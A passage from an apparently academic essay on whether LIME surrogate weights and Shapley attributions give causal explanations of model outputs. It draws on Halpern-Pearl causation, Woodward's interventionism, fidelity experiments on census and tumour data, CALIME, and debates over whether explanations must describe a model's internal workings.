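### Two words, both needed or either enough

The other example reuses the review containing both "superb" and "gripping". The earlier classifier was an OR model, which returns 1 if at least one of the words is present, whereas an AND model returns 1 only if both are. The table compares each model with a surrogate fitted, as before, to all four combinations, counted equally.

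| Words present | AND model | Its surrogate | OR model | Its surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| One | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The AND surrogate, like the OR surrogate, gives each word a weight of 0.5 and has an R² of 0.67. The two differ only in their constant terms, which a list of weights leaves out. Removing one word changes the AND model's output from 1 to 0, so the weight understates the effect under AND, whereas it overstates the effect under OR, as before.

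Both errors arise because each weight averages a word's effect when the other word is present and its effect when the other is absent. Under AND, these effects are 1 and 0, and under OR they are 0 and 1. The averages are the same, but this text contains both words, so only the effect with the other word present shows what removing one would do. Averaging can even give a decisive word zero weight. If a model returns 1 only when both words or neither are present, each word's effects are +1 and −1, so both weights are zero, although removing either word from the text would change the output.

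The AND and OR weights move apart when the combination with neither word counts for less in the fit. If it counts a tenth as much as each of the others, the AND weights rise to 0.85 and the OR weights fall to 0.15. At a hundredth, they are 0.98 and 0.02. As its importance approaches zero, they approach 1 and 0, the true effects of removing one word. But with both words removed, the limiting AND surrogate gives −1 and the limiting OR surrogate gives 1, while both models return 0.

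LIME's actual procedure for text falls between these extremes. It deletes a random number of distinct words, from one to all of them, so an altered copy lacks about half the words on average. At the default width, a copy that lacks half its words counts about half as much as the original. Mardaoui and Garreau derived formulas for the weights that LIME approaches as the number of altered copies grows. For a long text and a very wide neighbourhood, the formulas again give each of the two words about 0.5 under either rule. At the default width, they give each word about 0.63 for AND and 0.37 for OR. The weight is correctly larger for AND, but it would still be wrong to read either number as the effect of deleting a word.

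The formulas do support a weaker reading, that the weights can identify the words a simple model responds to. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that words in an AND rule get large positive weights while all other words get weights close to zero. They also proved that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, which extends the result to simple decision trees.

### Whether either word is a cause

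Philosophers call the OR case overdetermination, and it was a problem for theories of causation long before machine learning. The simplest counterfactual test, which lawyers call the "but-for" test, is whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the example of an arsonist who drops a match in a dry forest and lightning that strikes a tree. Each passes the test if the fire needed both, but if either was enough, neither passes and the fire seems to have had no cause.

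Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's solution was to look for counterfactual dependence "under certain contingencies" (*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, 2014). If the arsonist had not dropped the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, so does the match. Their original 2001 definition and its 2005 update both give this answer.

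Halpern's 2015 definition is stricter. When testing a possible cause, one may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. The match did drop, so the lightning alone is no longer a cause. The cause is the match and the lightning together, and each is only part of it. If the fire instead needs both, all three definitions count each as a cause. Halpern considers it a possible advantage that the 2015 definition distinguishes the two situations.

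Under the older definitions, each word in the text is a cause under both AND and OR, which fits the equal weights quite well. A weight of 0.5 under OR correctly indicates that the output depends on the word in some contingency. Under the 2015 definition, the equal weights hide a causal difference between AND and OR. The number 0.5 is not the effect of a change to this text in either case, and readers cannot tell from a list of weights which contingency makes the word matter.

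One way around the problem is to report separately which inputs are sufficient for an output and which are necessary. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) does this for black-box image classifiers, building on the 2015 definition. A set of pixels is sufficient if the classification stays the same when the algorithm masks everything else, and necessary if masking only that set changes the classification. In the two-word example, only both words together would be sufficient for the AND model, and either word alone would be necessary. For the OR model, either word alone would be sufficient, and only the pair would be necessary.

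Kelly and Chockler's results also show that the range over which such a claim holds can be irregular. They found a small set of pixels that was enough for a neural network to recognize a ladybug. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the network's classification to a newt, although it classified the whole photograph as a ladybug. A weighted sum cannot represent this well, because each pixel in it moves the score in the same direction whatever else is visible.

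### When the decision boundary is far away

Weights that are accurate for small changes in the score may still not show how to change the class label. Suppose the cubic model approves an input when its score is at least 1. Starting from x = 0, approval requires raising x to about 1.32. The narrow surrogate with slope −0.97 fits the model closely near x = 0, but extending its line to a score of 1 gives x = −1.03, where the model's score is −0.06. Lowering x further reduces the score.

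The surrogate fails because it was fitted to altered inputs close to x = 0, and none of these are near the boundary where the label changes. At the boundary, the score rises by about 4.3 for each unit of x, which cannot be inferred from those inputs. A wider neighbourhood would reach the boundary, but it would also include many irrelevant inputs.

Laugel and colleagues found this problem in a random forest trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They drew the boundary implied by LIME for three points. The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point. At one point, LIME's line sloped upwards while the nearest part of the forest's boundary sloped downwards. LIME had drawn its altered inputs from the whole input space, so features that mattered overall obscured those that mattered locally.

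Their method searches outwards from the input in growing spheres until it finds a point with the other label. It then draws altered inputs around that point and fits the surrogate to them. They measured how well each surrogate separated the forest's two labels among inputs very close to the original, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On data about credit card defaults, LIME averaged 0.67, LIME with a narrower neighbourhood 0.70, and the new method 0.85. The new method beat standard LIME by 0.08 to 0.18 on all five datasets. On the tennis-match dataset, narrowing LIME's neighbourhood slightly lowered its average.

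A surrogate centred on the boundary no longer describes how the model behaves near the input. In the cubic example, its slope is about +4.3, which is badly wrong as an estimate of how a small change at x = 0 would affect the score. This may be acceptable for a refused applicant, since the bank's decision depends on the label. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats small differences between applicants would need the surrogate centred on the input.

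### What measurements of fidelity show

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, tested how much a single average fidelity figure can leave out. One experiment also used interlocking crescents, with a small neural network as the black-box model. Burger picked 50 inputs where the network's output was almost exactly 0.5 and fitted a surrogate around each with 3,000 altered inputs. The surrogates were logistic models, which turn a weighted sum into a probability. Burger then compared each surrogate with the network on 4,500 fresh inputs.

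The mean squared difference between surrogate and network was 0.054 overall but 0.109 close to the explained input. Only 4.3% of the fresh inputs were that close, so they hardly affected the average. At the explained inputs, the surrogates were wrong by 0.19 on average. A surrogate might thus give 0.31 or 0.69 where the network gives 0.50, which is a large error for a local explanation. These inputs lay on the decision boundary, so being near the boundary does not guarantee a good fit if the neighbourhood is too wide.

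Burger's main LIME experiment used the Adult dataset of US census records. Burger split the data at random ten times and, for each split, trained a random forest of 100 trees on six features: age, weekly hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. Burger then chose 25 people from each split, 250 in all, and fitted six surrogates for each person.

The surrogates differed only in the 1,500 altered inputs used to fit them. The reference version drew whole records from the 150 most similar people in the training data, and a second version repeated the draw. Three versions shuffled the values of some or all features between records in the reference sample. The last version used LIME's sampling. Burger turned off binning and tested every surrogate on the 50 most similar people in data that neither the forest nor the surrogates had used.

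| Altered inputs | Mean squared error on similar people | Mean error at the input itself | Top feature differs from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar real records (reference) | 0.0064 | 0.043 | – |
| Same, drawn again | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 8% |
| Numerical features shuffled | 0.0064 | 0.034 | 16% |
| Categorical features shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 18% |
| All features shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 20% |
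| LIME's own sampling | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 90% |

LIME's own sampling did much worse than the others. Its typical error (root mean square) was about 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the reference. About 18% of its outputs on similar people were below 0 or above 1, so they could not be probabilities. However, the test used similar real people, which favours surrogates fitted to such people, while LIME's sampling covers a wider range of inputs than the 150 similar records. It may therefore not be worse for every purpose. Burger also warns that LIME's sampling differs from the rest in several ways, so the experiment cannot show why it did worse.

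The other five are almost equally accurate, yet shuffling all the features changed the most important feature for one person in five. Even redrawing the sample changed it for 8% of people. Two surrogates can therefore match the forest equally well on similar people but differ in which feature they rank as most important.

A likely reason is that some features move together in real records. Marital status and family relationship overlap, since a husband is always married. A surrogate can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on its predictions for real people, but the weights would then imply a different effect of changing marital status alone. Good predictions for similar people therefore don't establish the effect of changing one feature, which has to be tested by changing only that feature. Whether such a change makes sense when the features are linked is a separate question.

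### Error rates and severe tests

Some of this instability is only sampling noise. The weights change slightly when LIME draws another set of altered inputs, and drawing more inputs reduces the change. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the weights converge as the number of samples grows. Their theorem requires an extremely large number of samples at the default width, but when they ran LIME 100 times with 5,000 samples per run, the weights were close to the theoretical values.

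Watson criticizes LIME and similar methods for not estimating how often they are wrong. The criticism relies on a standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that we have evidence for a claim only if it has passed a severe test, one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. A test can err by accepting a feature that makes no difference or by missing one that does, and a severe test makes both errors rare. Watson adds that popular methods do not specify how far from the input their claims hold.

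Reporting standard errors, as statisticians do for ordinary regressions, would help, but it would not show how well a straight line describes the curve. The standard error measures only how much the slope would vary if someone repeated the sampling in the same neighbourhood. In the cubic example with 5,000 altered inputs, the slope of −0.25 has a standard error of about 0.02, and the slope of +2 has one of about 0.09. Both slopes are more than ten standard errors from zero, so both would pass a conventional significance test despite having opposite signs.

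Watson recognizes this and proposes also reporting how each weight and its standard error vary with the size of the neighbourhood. If the weights change greatly, he advises caution or abandoning the linear approximation. This would reveal the problem with the cubic model, whose slope runs from −1 to +2 as s grows from 0 to 1, but to learn which slope is right for a given change, one has to query the model directly. At x = 0.1, the surrogate with slope +2 predicts a score of 0.2, but the model returns −0.099. This single run of the model is a severe test of the claim that a small increase in x raises the score.

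*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) presents a method with built-in error control that doesn't use linear weights. The method looks for conditions that make an output likely. It measures each condition's probability of sufficiency, which is how often the output occurs when the condition holds, and its probability of necessity, which is how often the condition holds when the output occurs. If the four combinations of two words being present or absent are equally likely, the presence of one word has a sufficiency of 0.5 and a necessity of 1 under AND. Under OR, its sufficiency is 1 and its necessity is 0.67. These measures therefore distinguish the AND and OR models even though their linear weights are equal.

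The method accepts a condition only if a statistical test shows that its sufficiency exceeds a threshold, and the user sets the maximum rate of false acceptances in advance. Watson and colleagues proved that no other method with the same maximum rate finds more of the right conditions. The probabilities still depend on a chosen distribution of inputs, so the problem of the neighbourhood remains, but the choice is at least part of the stated claim.

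Schuster and Boge assess trustworthiness by consistency. They first require a single method to be robust, meaning that it gives similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. If two cases z₁ and z₂ are closer than some tolerance ε, their explanations X(z₁) and X(z₂) should be closer than some tolerance δ. They then compare methods with the same goal, which should agree about the same case but not agree blindly about cases that differ. The user sets the tolerances to suit the context. Schuster and Boge cite evidence that popular methods often fail these tests, including disagreements between LIME and SHAP.

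They treat these criteria as necessary for trust and accept that consistent explanations can still be wrong. In the cubic model with s = 1, for example, the surrogate's slope is 2 at x = 0 and 2.03 at x = 0.1, so similar inputs get similar explanations. At x = 1 the slope is 5, so a clearly different input gets a different explanation. The method looks robust, yet its slope at x = 0 has the wrong sign for small changes. Disagreement can also mislead, because surrogates with s = 0.1 and s = 1 give different slopes but describe changes of different sizes. A requirement that methods share a goal would have to include that they describe the same range of changes.

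Schuster and Boge rely on consistency because they think explanations usually have no ground truth. That worry is reasonable for claims about a model's internal processes but, like Páez's similar argument, it does not apply to claims about what the model would return for another input.

### What a surrogate would have to report

To make a testable claim, a surrogate would need a measured range, a margin of error, its full equation including the constant, and a statement of whether it predicts the score or the label. The bank might say that the loan surrogate gives the score to within 0.02 for incomes of 30 to 50 and debts of 10 to 30, in thousands of dollars. One error larger than 0.02 inside that range would refute the claim. A weight of +0.0125 on its own is much harder to refute, because its defender can always reply that the change was too large or the error too small to matter.

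The bank could test the statement on 300 fresh inputs drawn at random from the range. If the surrogate failed on 1% or more of the range, it would stay within the margin on all 300 less than 5% of the time. The test is therefore a severe test of the claim that failures are rare, but it could easily miss a sudden jump in a tiny region. An applicant considering a particular change should therefore ask the bank to run the model on exactly that change. If the change is meant to secure approval, the bank should check the label as well as the score.

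Random inputs usually change several features at once, so the bank would also have to test changes to one feature at a time. The same applies to text, where deleting each word in turn from a review with 35 distinct words takes 35 queries, compared with the 5,000 that LIME makes by default. The results would show that single deletions change the output under AND but not under OR. One more query, removing together all the words that the surrogate treats as irrelevant, would apply Sullivan's elimination rule to that review.

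## Whether changing a model's inputs counts as an intervention

Querying a model shows what it returns for another input, but on Woodward's account the result has causal meaning only if the change of input was an intervention. Whether it was depends on what LIME changes. The number 40 in the bank's records stands for a property of the applicant, an annual income of $40,000. Either can change without the other. A clerk might mistype 40 as 50, or the applicant might get a raise after submitting the form.

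*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses separate symbols for an object's true features and the inputs fed to the algorithm. Normally each true feature determines the matching input. An intervention on an input cuts this link and sets the input to a chosen value, while the true feature stays as it was. Likewise, the output is what the system returns, not the real-world fact it is meant to predict. Janzing and colleagues argue that to work out the effect of such an intervention, one only needs to know that the inputs cause the output. It does not matter, for example, whether income affects debt, debt affects income, or something else affects both.

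### A query as an experiment

Buijsman found that changing a model's inputs meets Woodward's four conditions for an intervention, except that no causation is present. But a query to the bank's program is an event with causes and effects, so the conditions can apply in full. When LIME enters an income of 50, the first two conditions still hold, because the query alone sets that number and can affect the score only through it.

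LIME meets the third condition because it chooses new values with a random number generator, and nothing that influences the generator also influences the score. An auditor who instead looked up past applicants with incomes of 50 would not be intervening, and whatever raised those people's incomes may also have changed their debts.

The fourth condition, on the effect's other causes, needs more care because LIME usually changes several features at once. For tabular data, it draws each feature separately, which satisfies the requirement of statistical independence as worded in Woodward's 2003 book. For text, the deletions are not independent. LIME first chooses how many words to delete and then which ones, so in a long text, the chance that a given word has been deleted is a half, but it rises to two-thirds if another word is known to have been deleted. The least-squares fit corrects for this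 by estimating all the weights together, but only to the extent that the words' effects are additive.

Datta, Sen and Zick had already measured the influence of inputs in this way in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), and Janzing and colleagues credit them with the main ideas. For example, a moving company's hiring software might use an applicant's sex and ability to lift heavy weights as inputs. If both are correlated with getting hired and with each other in the company's records, the records alone may not show whether the software discriminates. To measure the influence of sex on one applicant's result, Datta and colleagues keep lifting ability fixed and change only the sex.

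Setting the income figure in a model's input is an intervention on that figure, and a cleaner one than the interventions in most drug trials. The applicant's actual income isn't intervened on and stays at $40,000.

### Inputs that describe nobody

Changing features separately can produce off-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) criticizes methods that measure a feature's importance by shuffling its values among the records and checking how much worse the model then predicts. If a model takes both sex and pregnancy as inputs, shuffling one of them gives it records of pregnant men as often as records of pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the further examples of retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born.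 LIME can create the same combinations without shuffling, because it draws each feature separately.

Burger measured how often this happens in the census data. LIME's own sampling produced physically impossible values, such as negative working hours, in only 0.2% of altered inputs. But a detector that compared each input with its nearest real records flagged 36% as unusual, against 10% of fresh real records. Simpler sampling can produce many more impossible inputs. Most people have no capital gains or losses, and adding Gaussian noise to both zeros makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three-quarters of cases. In Burger's test with five numerical features, 73% of the inputs made this way were physically impossible. Preserving the correlations between features did not help, because correlated noise can also make values negative.

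Sampling features separately distorts the data more when the features are more strongly correlated. For the radius and perimeter of tumour cells, which have a correlation of 0.998, Burger's detector flagged 66% of inputs with independent noise and 12% with correlated noise. For radius and texture, which have a correlation of about 0.31, it flagged 7% with either kind of noise.

Hooker and Mentch show why unusual inputs can mislead. They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, so they knew how much each feature mattered. The first five features had equal weights. When all the features were independent, shuffling each feature's values ranked the features correctly for random forests and neural networks. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked those two above the other three for both kinds of model, and often above a feature with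 a larger weight. For linear models trained on the same data, it still ranked all the features correctly.

A smaller simulation shows the cause, using an outcome that depended on only one of two correlated features. A random forest learned this where it had data, but it had almost no training cases in which one feature was high and the other low. For such inputs, each tree predicted an average of cases from one end of the data or the other, and some trees used the wrong end. The forest's output therefore varied with the irrelevant feature too.

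However, Hooker and Mentch compare the importance scores with the process that generated the data. The scores are not wrong in this respect as a description of the forest, because the forest does respond to the irrelevant feature when the two features disagree. If someone enters "male" and "pregnant" and the model returns 0.7, that is the model's actual output for that input. Such an intervention is also possible, since anyone with access to the program can carry it out.

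Interventions often create combinations that do not otherwise occur. An experimenter who sets a barometer's dial can produce a low reading under high air pressure, which a working barometer never shows. The experimenter can then see that low readings do not cause storms. In the moving company's case, an auditor has to vary sex and lifting ability separately to find out which one the software uses, even if the records contain hardly any women who can lift heavy weights.

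The atmosphere obeys the same laws whatever the barometer reads, but training gives no reason to expect a model to behave sensibly on inputs unlike its data. This matters for surrogates because each weight is fitted to the model's outputs across the whole neighbourhood. Every query may accurately report the model's output, but if a third of the queries concern people who could hardly exist, erratic outputs for them can distort the weight that an ordinary applicant reads. Burger thinks studying hypothetical inputs is legitimate as long as the explanation states that this is its aim.

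Hooker and Mentch recommend either training a new model without the feature or shuffling the feature's values only in ways consistent with the other features. Retraining shows whether a model can predict well without the feature, but not whether the bank's existing model uses it. Restricted shuffling keeps the inputs realistic, but it can barely change the feature's values when the features nearly always move together.

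### Two features that are always equal

Suppose the bank records each applicant's income twice, once from a payslip (x₁) and once from tax records (x₂), and the two figures have matched for every applicant so far. One model returns x₁, another returns x₂, and a third returns their average. All three give the same output for every applicant on record, so testing them on the bank's records can't tell them apart, but querying them with different values for x₁ and x₂ can. Linear surrogates fitted to such queries have weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), respectively.

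The weights can differ much more than this. The model 3x₁ − 2x₂ also agrees with the others on every real case, but its surrogate has weights of (3, −2), which seem to mean that a higher taxable income counts against the applicant. Any pair of weights that adds to 1 belongs to some model that agrees with the others on the bank's data.

These are real differences between the models. If a clerk mistypes the payslip figure as 50 instead of 40, the first model's output rises by 10, the second's does not change, the third's rises by 5 and the fourth's by 30. An applicant would benefit from forging a payslip under the first model but not under the second. If the two features were sex and lifting ability, and every past applicant who could lift heavy weights was a man, a model that used sex would agree with one that used lifting ability until a woman who could lift heavy weights applied.

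The differences don't matter to an honest applicant who wants to know what a raise would do. A raise of 10 increases both figures by 10, which increases the output of all four models by 10. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines give redundant measurements as one reason variables can be functions of each other. They suggest that the most principled response may be to split the analysis so that no part contains variables related in this way. Here that would mean treating the two figures as a single variable, income, with a weight of 1 in every model.

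The data provide no reason to prefer any of the four models, so which one a bank ends up with may depend on accidents of training, such as random starting values. The differences between the models are therefore uninteresting to an economist who wants to learn about repayment. But an engineer responsible for the bank's system would want to know them, because they determine what its model will do with the next typing error.

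### Whether to respect dependence among features

The same question has divided researchers who work on Shapley values, the attributions behind SHAP. To calculate them, one starts from the model's average output and reveals the input's features one at a time, recording how the expected output changes. Each feature's attribution is the average change it produces over all possible orders. Researchers disagree about how to fill in the features that are still hidden.

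In Janzing and colleagues' first example, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model returns x₁. The average output is 0.5, and the input to explain is (1, 1). A conditional attribution fills in hidden features from records that match the revealed ones. If x₂ = 1 is revealed first, x₁ must also be 1, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. If x₂ is revealed second, it adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, x₂ gets an attribution of 0.25, although the model never uses it.

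A marginal attribution draws values for the hidden features from all the records, regardless of the revealed values. Revealing x₂ therefore doesn't change how x₁ is filled in, so the expected output stays at 0.5 and x₂ gets an attribution of zero. The same calculation for the other three models gives the following values.

| Model | Surrogate's weights | Marginal attribution | Conditional attribution |
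|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | (3, −2) | (1.5, −1) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Conditional attributions use only the model's outputs on cases that occur, so they cannot distinguish models that agree on those cases. Marginal attributions can distinguish such models because they ignore the dependence between features, and so can also use the model's outputs on combinations of feature values that do not occur.

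SHAP's inventors defined their method with conditional expectations but approximated them with marginal ones, which are much easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right all along. In Pearl's notation, the effect of setting one input among three is

E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = ∫ E[Y | x₁, x₂, x₃] p(x₂, x₃) dx₂ dx₃.

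The formula uses p(x₂, x₃) rather than p(x₂, x₃ | x₁) because setting the first input gives no information about the other two. The formula still preserves the relation between the second and third inputs, which LIME's tabular sampling also breaks. LIME therefore produces less realistic inputs than Janzing and colleagues' argument requires.

They also compared the two kinds of attribution on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone measurements of people's movements. They took the correct attribution to be the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. Marginal attributions came much closer to this standard. But for linear models the standard is mathematically identical to the marginal attribution, so apart from sampling error the comparison could not have come out differently. The case for marginal attributions therefore has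 to rest on the argument from interventions.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) rejects the separation between real features and model inputs. It uses the causal relations among the real features to work out what else would change if one of them were changed. This also differs from conditional attribution, which would use what a person's high income indicates about their other features, rather than how raising their income would change those features.

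The loan surrogate gives a different number under each of these readings. Entering an income of 50 instead of 40, with the debt left at 20, raises the fitted score by 0.125. Suppose that a real raise of 10 would let the applicant pay off 5 of the debt. The score would then rise by 0.125 + 0.075 = 0.20. Suppose also that people in the bank's records who earn 10 more owe 5 more on average, since banks lend more to high earners. Then learning that an applicant earns 10 more should raise our estimate of the score by only 0.125 − 0.075 = 0.05. All three numbers are correct, but the first describes a change to an input, the second a change to a person, and the third a difference between people.

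Only the first is about the model alone, so marginal attributions suit questions about the model. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) likewise treats the prediction as an event and the inputs as its possible causes, and assumes that each input can change without the others. But it accepts that advising people on how to get a different outcome requires knowing how the features affect one another.

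### Several ways to remove the ears

Each change in these examples sets an input to a specific number. LIME instead often switches constructed features, such as image patches, words and bins, on and off. *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) describes LIME's reliance on converting all data into a binary format as a significant limitation.

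When LIME greys out the patches that contain a husky's ears, it intervenes on the pixels, but not necessarily on the presence of ears. A grey patch has a colour and sharp edges of its own. If these lower the "husky" score, greying affects the output by a route that bypasses the ears, which Woodward's second condition forbids. A fall in the score therefore doesn't establish that the score depended on the ears. The classifier might also respond differently if the ears were blurred, covered with fur or replaced with the background.

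Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when setting a variable to a value leaves open the values of the underlying causes. In their hypothetical example, two components of total cholesterol have opposite effects: LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Researchers, however, believe that high total cholesterol causes the disease. Total cholesterol is medium when one component is high and the other low, and the risk of heart disease is then 10% if HDL is high and 80% if LDL is high. The risk for the whole population, calculated from the example's other figures, is about 48%, so bringing people's total cholesterol to medium could greatly reduce their risk or greatly increase it.

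A randomized trial would measure the effect of whichever diet or drug the experimenters used, but its results would not show that another way of reaching the same cholesterol level could have the opposite effect. LIME has the same limitation when it always removes a patch in the same way, and drawing more altered images does not help. Spirtes and Scheines think that, without further information, the most informative answer is the full range of possible effects.

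Bins cause this trouble even for a single number. If LIME reports on the statement "income is between 35 and 48", making the statement false could mean an income of 20 or an income of 60. With the debt at 20, the bank's model returns 0.26 for an income of 20 and 0.86 for an income of 60. The model's outputs at incomes of 20, 30, 50 and 60 average 0.49, compared with 0.40 for the applicant. A surrogate fitted to these five cases, counted equally, would give the statement a weight of −0.09. The applicant might infer that leaving the bin raises the score a little, but a higher income raises it considerably and a lower income reduces it.

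The ambiguity of a constructed feature does not always matter. Spirtes and Scheines also consider a version of their example in which medium cholesterol carries a 30% risk of heart disease whichever component is high. The effect on heart disease is then determinate, although the effect on another disease may still depend on how cholesterol is changed. Deleting a word also has a determinate effect if the classifier only counts words, because a count can be zero in only one way. If the classifier uses word order, deleting a word may have a different effect from replacing it with a neutral one. To test a claim about ears, someone can remove them in several ways and check whether the score falls by about the same amount each time.

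### A neighbourhood that follows causal relations

Cinquini and Guidotti try to avoid unrealistic inputs by changing how LIME generates its neighbourhood. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 24-year-old who left education after high school. LIME may then query the model about a 24-year-old with a doctorate, a combination they consider implausible because education depends on age.

CALIME first runs a causal discovery algorithm on a reference dataset to infer which features affect which. The algorithm assumes that no hidden factor influences several features, that there are no feedback loops and that the data have no selection bias. CALIME then fits a probability distribution to each feature that has no causes among the others, and trains a regression model to predict every other feature from its causes. To make an altered input, it picks some of the features without causes, draws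 new values for them and recalculates the features that depend on them. For example, if age is the only cause of education, education can change only if age does. The remaining steps are the same as in LIME.

Cinquini and Guidotti tested CALIME on random forests and neural networks trained on five datasets. Its altered inputs were closer to real records than LIME's and included fewer outliers. R² rose from 0.49 to 0.68 on data about red wines, from 0.65 to 0.73 on tumour cells and from 0.40 to 0.45 on segments of outdoor photographs, but hardly at all on banknotes (0.657 to 0.661). LIME did slightly better for a neural network on the tumour data when the surrogates used 30 features (0.44 against 0.41). CALIME gave more similar explanations for similar inputs when the surrogates used more than four features, but LIME was at least as stable with four or fewer. CALIME took about ten times as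 long as LIME, and it works only with continuous features.

The R² figures are hard to compare because Cinquini and Guidotti scored each surrogate on its own altered inputs. CALIME's inputs lie closer to the real data, so its surrogates were scored on a different and possibly easier task. None of the tests checked whether a weight predicts what happens when someone changes a single feature.

The inferred causal relations may also be wrong. For the banknotes, the algorithm inferred that the feature called entropy causes the one called variance, which influences the one called curtosis. Cinquini and Guidotti think this reflects a physical process. But all three are measurements of the same digital image, so it seems more likely that they vary together because the images vary.

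Even with the right causal graph, CALIME's weights would not give the effects of changing a person's circumstances. If the black-box model is exactly linear, least squares recovers its coefficients from any neighbourhood in which the features vary enough to be told apart. CALIME and LIME would then report the same weights, apart from the shrinkage that the lasso adds. Growing a year older would change the score by the weight for age, plus the weight for education times the extra education that comes with that year, and no single weight equals that total. If education is an exact linear function of age throughout the neighbourhood, the fit cannot separate their two weights. CALIME is therefore best understood as describing the same model as LIME, but over more realistic inputs.

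### Which causal model LIME ignores

In *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) argues that researchers disagree about explanations because they neglect the causal model that governs the system. In Karimi's view, a LIME surrogate estimates a local causal equation, Y ≈ Σ wᵢXᵢ, but LIME changes inputs independently and so ignores the causal relations that produced them. The surrogate then captures the model's arbitrary behaviour on unrealistic inputs "rather than the true causal mechanism". Karimi also notes that people can deliberately build models that make such methods give misleading explanations.

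The diagnosis is right about what can go wrong with the fit, but whether the surrogate has missed the true mechanism depends on which mechanism is meant. Karimi distinguishes the causal model of the world from that of the machine-learning model, and assigns questions about feature weights to the second. There, the inputs have no causes that matter, because whoever runs the program sets them. Education's dependence on age belongs to the causal model of the world. LIME ignores this dependence, but so does the bank's program, which calculates a score for a 24-year-old with a doctorate without checking whether that combination is plausible.

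Karimi offers a proof that explanation requires the true causal model. It considers six questions, ranging from what generates the data to why a decision would have been different with another input. The theorem is that anyone with the wrong causal model will answer at least one of the six incorrectly. This follows almost immediately from the assumption that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the questions. The theorem also doesn't specify which question the person will get wrong. Someone who knows nothing about how income affects debt will fail to explain the bank's data, but can still find out exactly what the bank's model returns when the income field changes from 40 to 50.

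## Whether an explanation must describe the model's internal workings

Suppose two lenders score applicants by adding up points for income, savings and time in the current job, each from 0 to 9. Lender A's program adds the income and savings points first, then the job points. Lender B's adds the savings and job points first, then the income points. An applicant with 1, 2 and 3 points gets a score of 6 from both.

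| | A: (x + y) + z | B: x + (y + z) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial sum | 3 | 5 |
| Score | 6 | 6 |
| Score if a fault sets the partial sum to 0 | 3 | 1 |

For each applicant, the two programs return the same score, so LIME's core procedure fits the surrogate x + y + z to both. This surrogate is exact for every input and easily meets Woodward's conditions for a minimal explanation. But it does not show which numbers a program adds first, so nobody could use it to predict what a fault in the partial sum would do.

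LIME doesn't use a model's internals, and its inventors regard this as a strength because the same method works on any model. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues object that the surrogate "lacks any connection to the internal causal dynamics" of the model it imitates. Whether this is a defect depends on whether explaining a model's score requires describing its internal workings.

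### Explaining by tracing the process

Wesley Salmon, whose birth control example counted against Hempel's model, came to think that explaining an event means tracing the causal processes and interactions that led to it. A rolling billiard ball is a causal process, and a collision between two balls is an interaction. On this view, we explain why the eight ball moved by tracing the motion from the cue to the cue ball, then to the eight ball.

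Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, holds that explanations describe mechanisms, which he defines as "entities and activities organized such that they exhibit the explanandum phenomenon" (quoted in Yao 2021, *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*). One of his main examples is a set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, which predict the shape of a nerve impulse from the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the part that gives the membrane's permeability to their measurements, without knowing what let the ions through. Craver thinks that this part describes the membrane's behaviour without explaining it, and that an explanation required the discovery of ion channels. A surrogate seems to be in the same position, since LIME also chooses the surrogate's weights to fit the model's measured outputs.

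In *What is Interpretability?* (2021), Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher apply several standard accounts of explanation, including Salmon's, to a neural network that classifies mammograms. A causal-mechanical explanation of one classification would trace the signal from the pixels through each layer of the network to the output. Nobody could take in such an explanation, but Erasmus et al. argue that it is still an explanation, because complexity only makes it harder to understand. On this view, black-box models already have explanations, but people lack a way to make them understandable.

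### The interventionist reply

An interventionist can reply that a surrogate already describes causes. Geiger and colleagues accept that any model's behaviour amounts to a causal model with just two variables, where the input causes the output. Changing the input is an intervention on the first variable, so they consider a match between a surrogate's outputs and the model's to be obviously causal.

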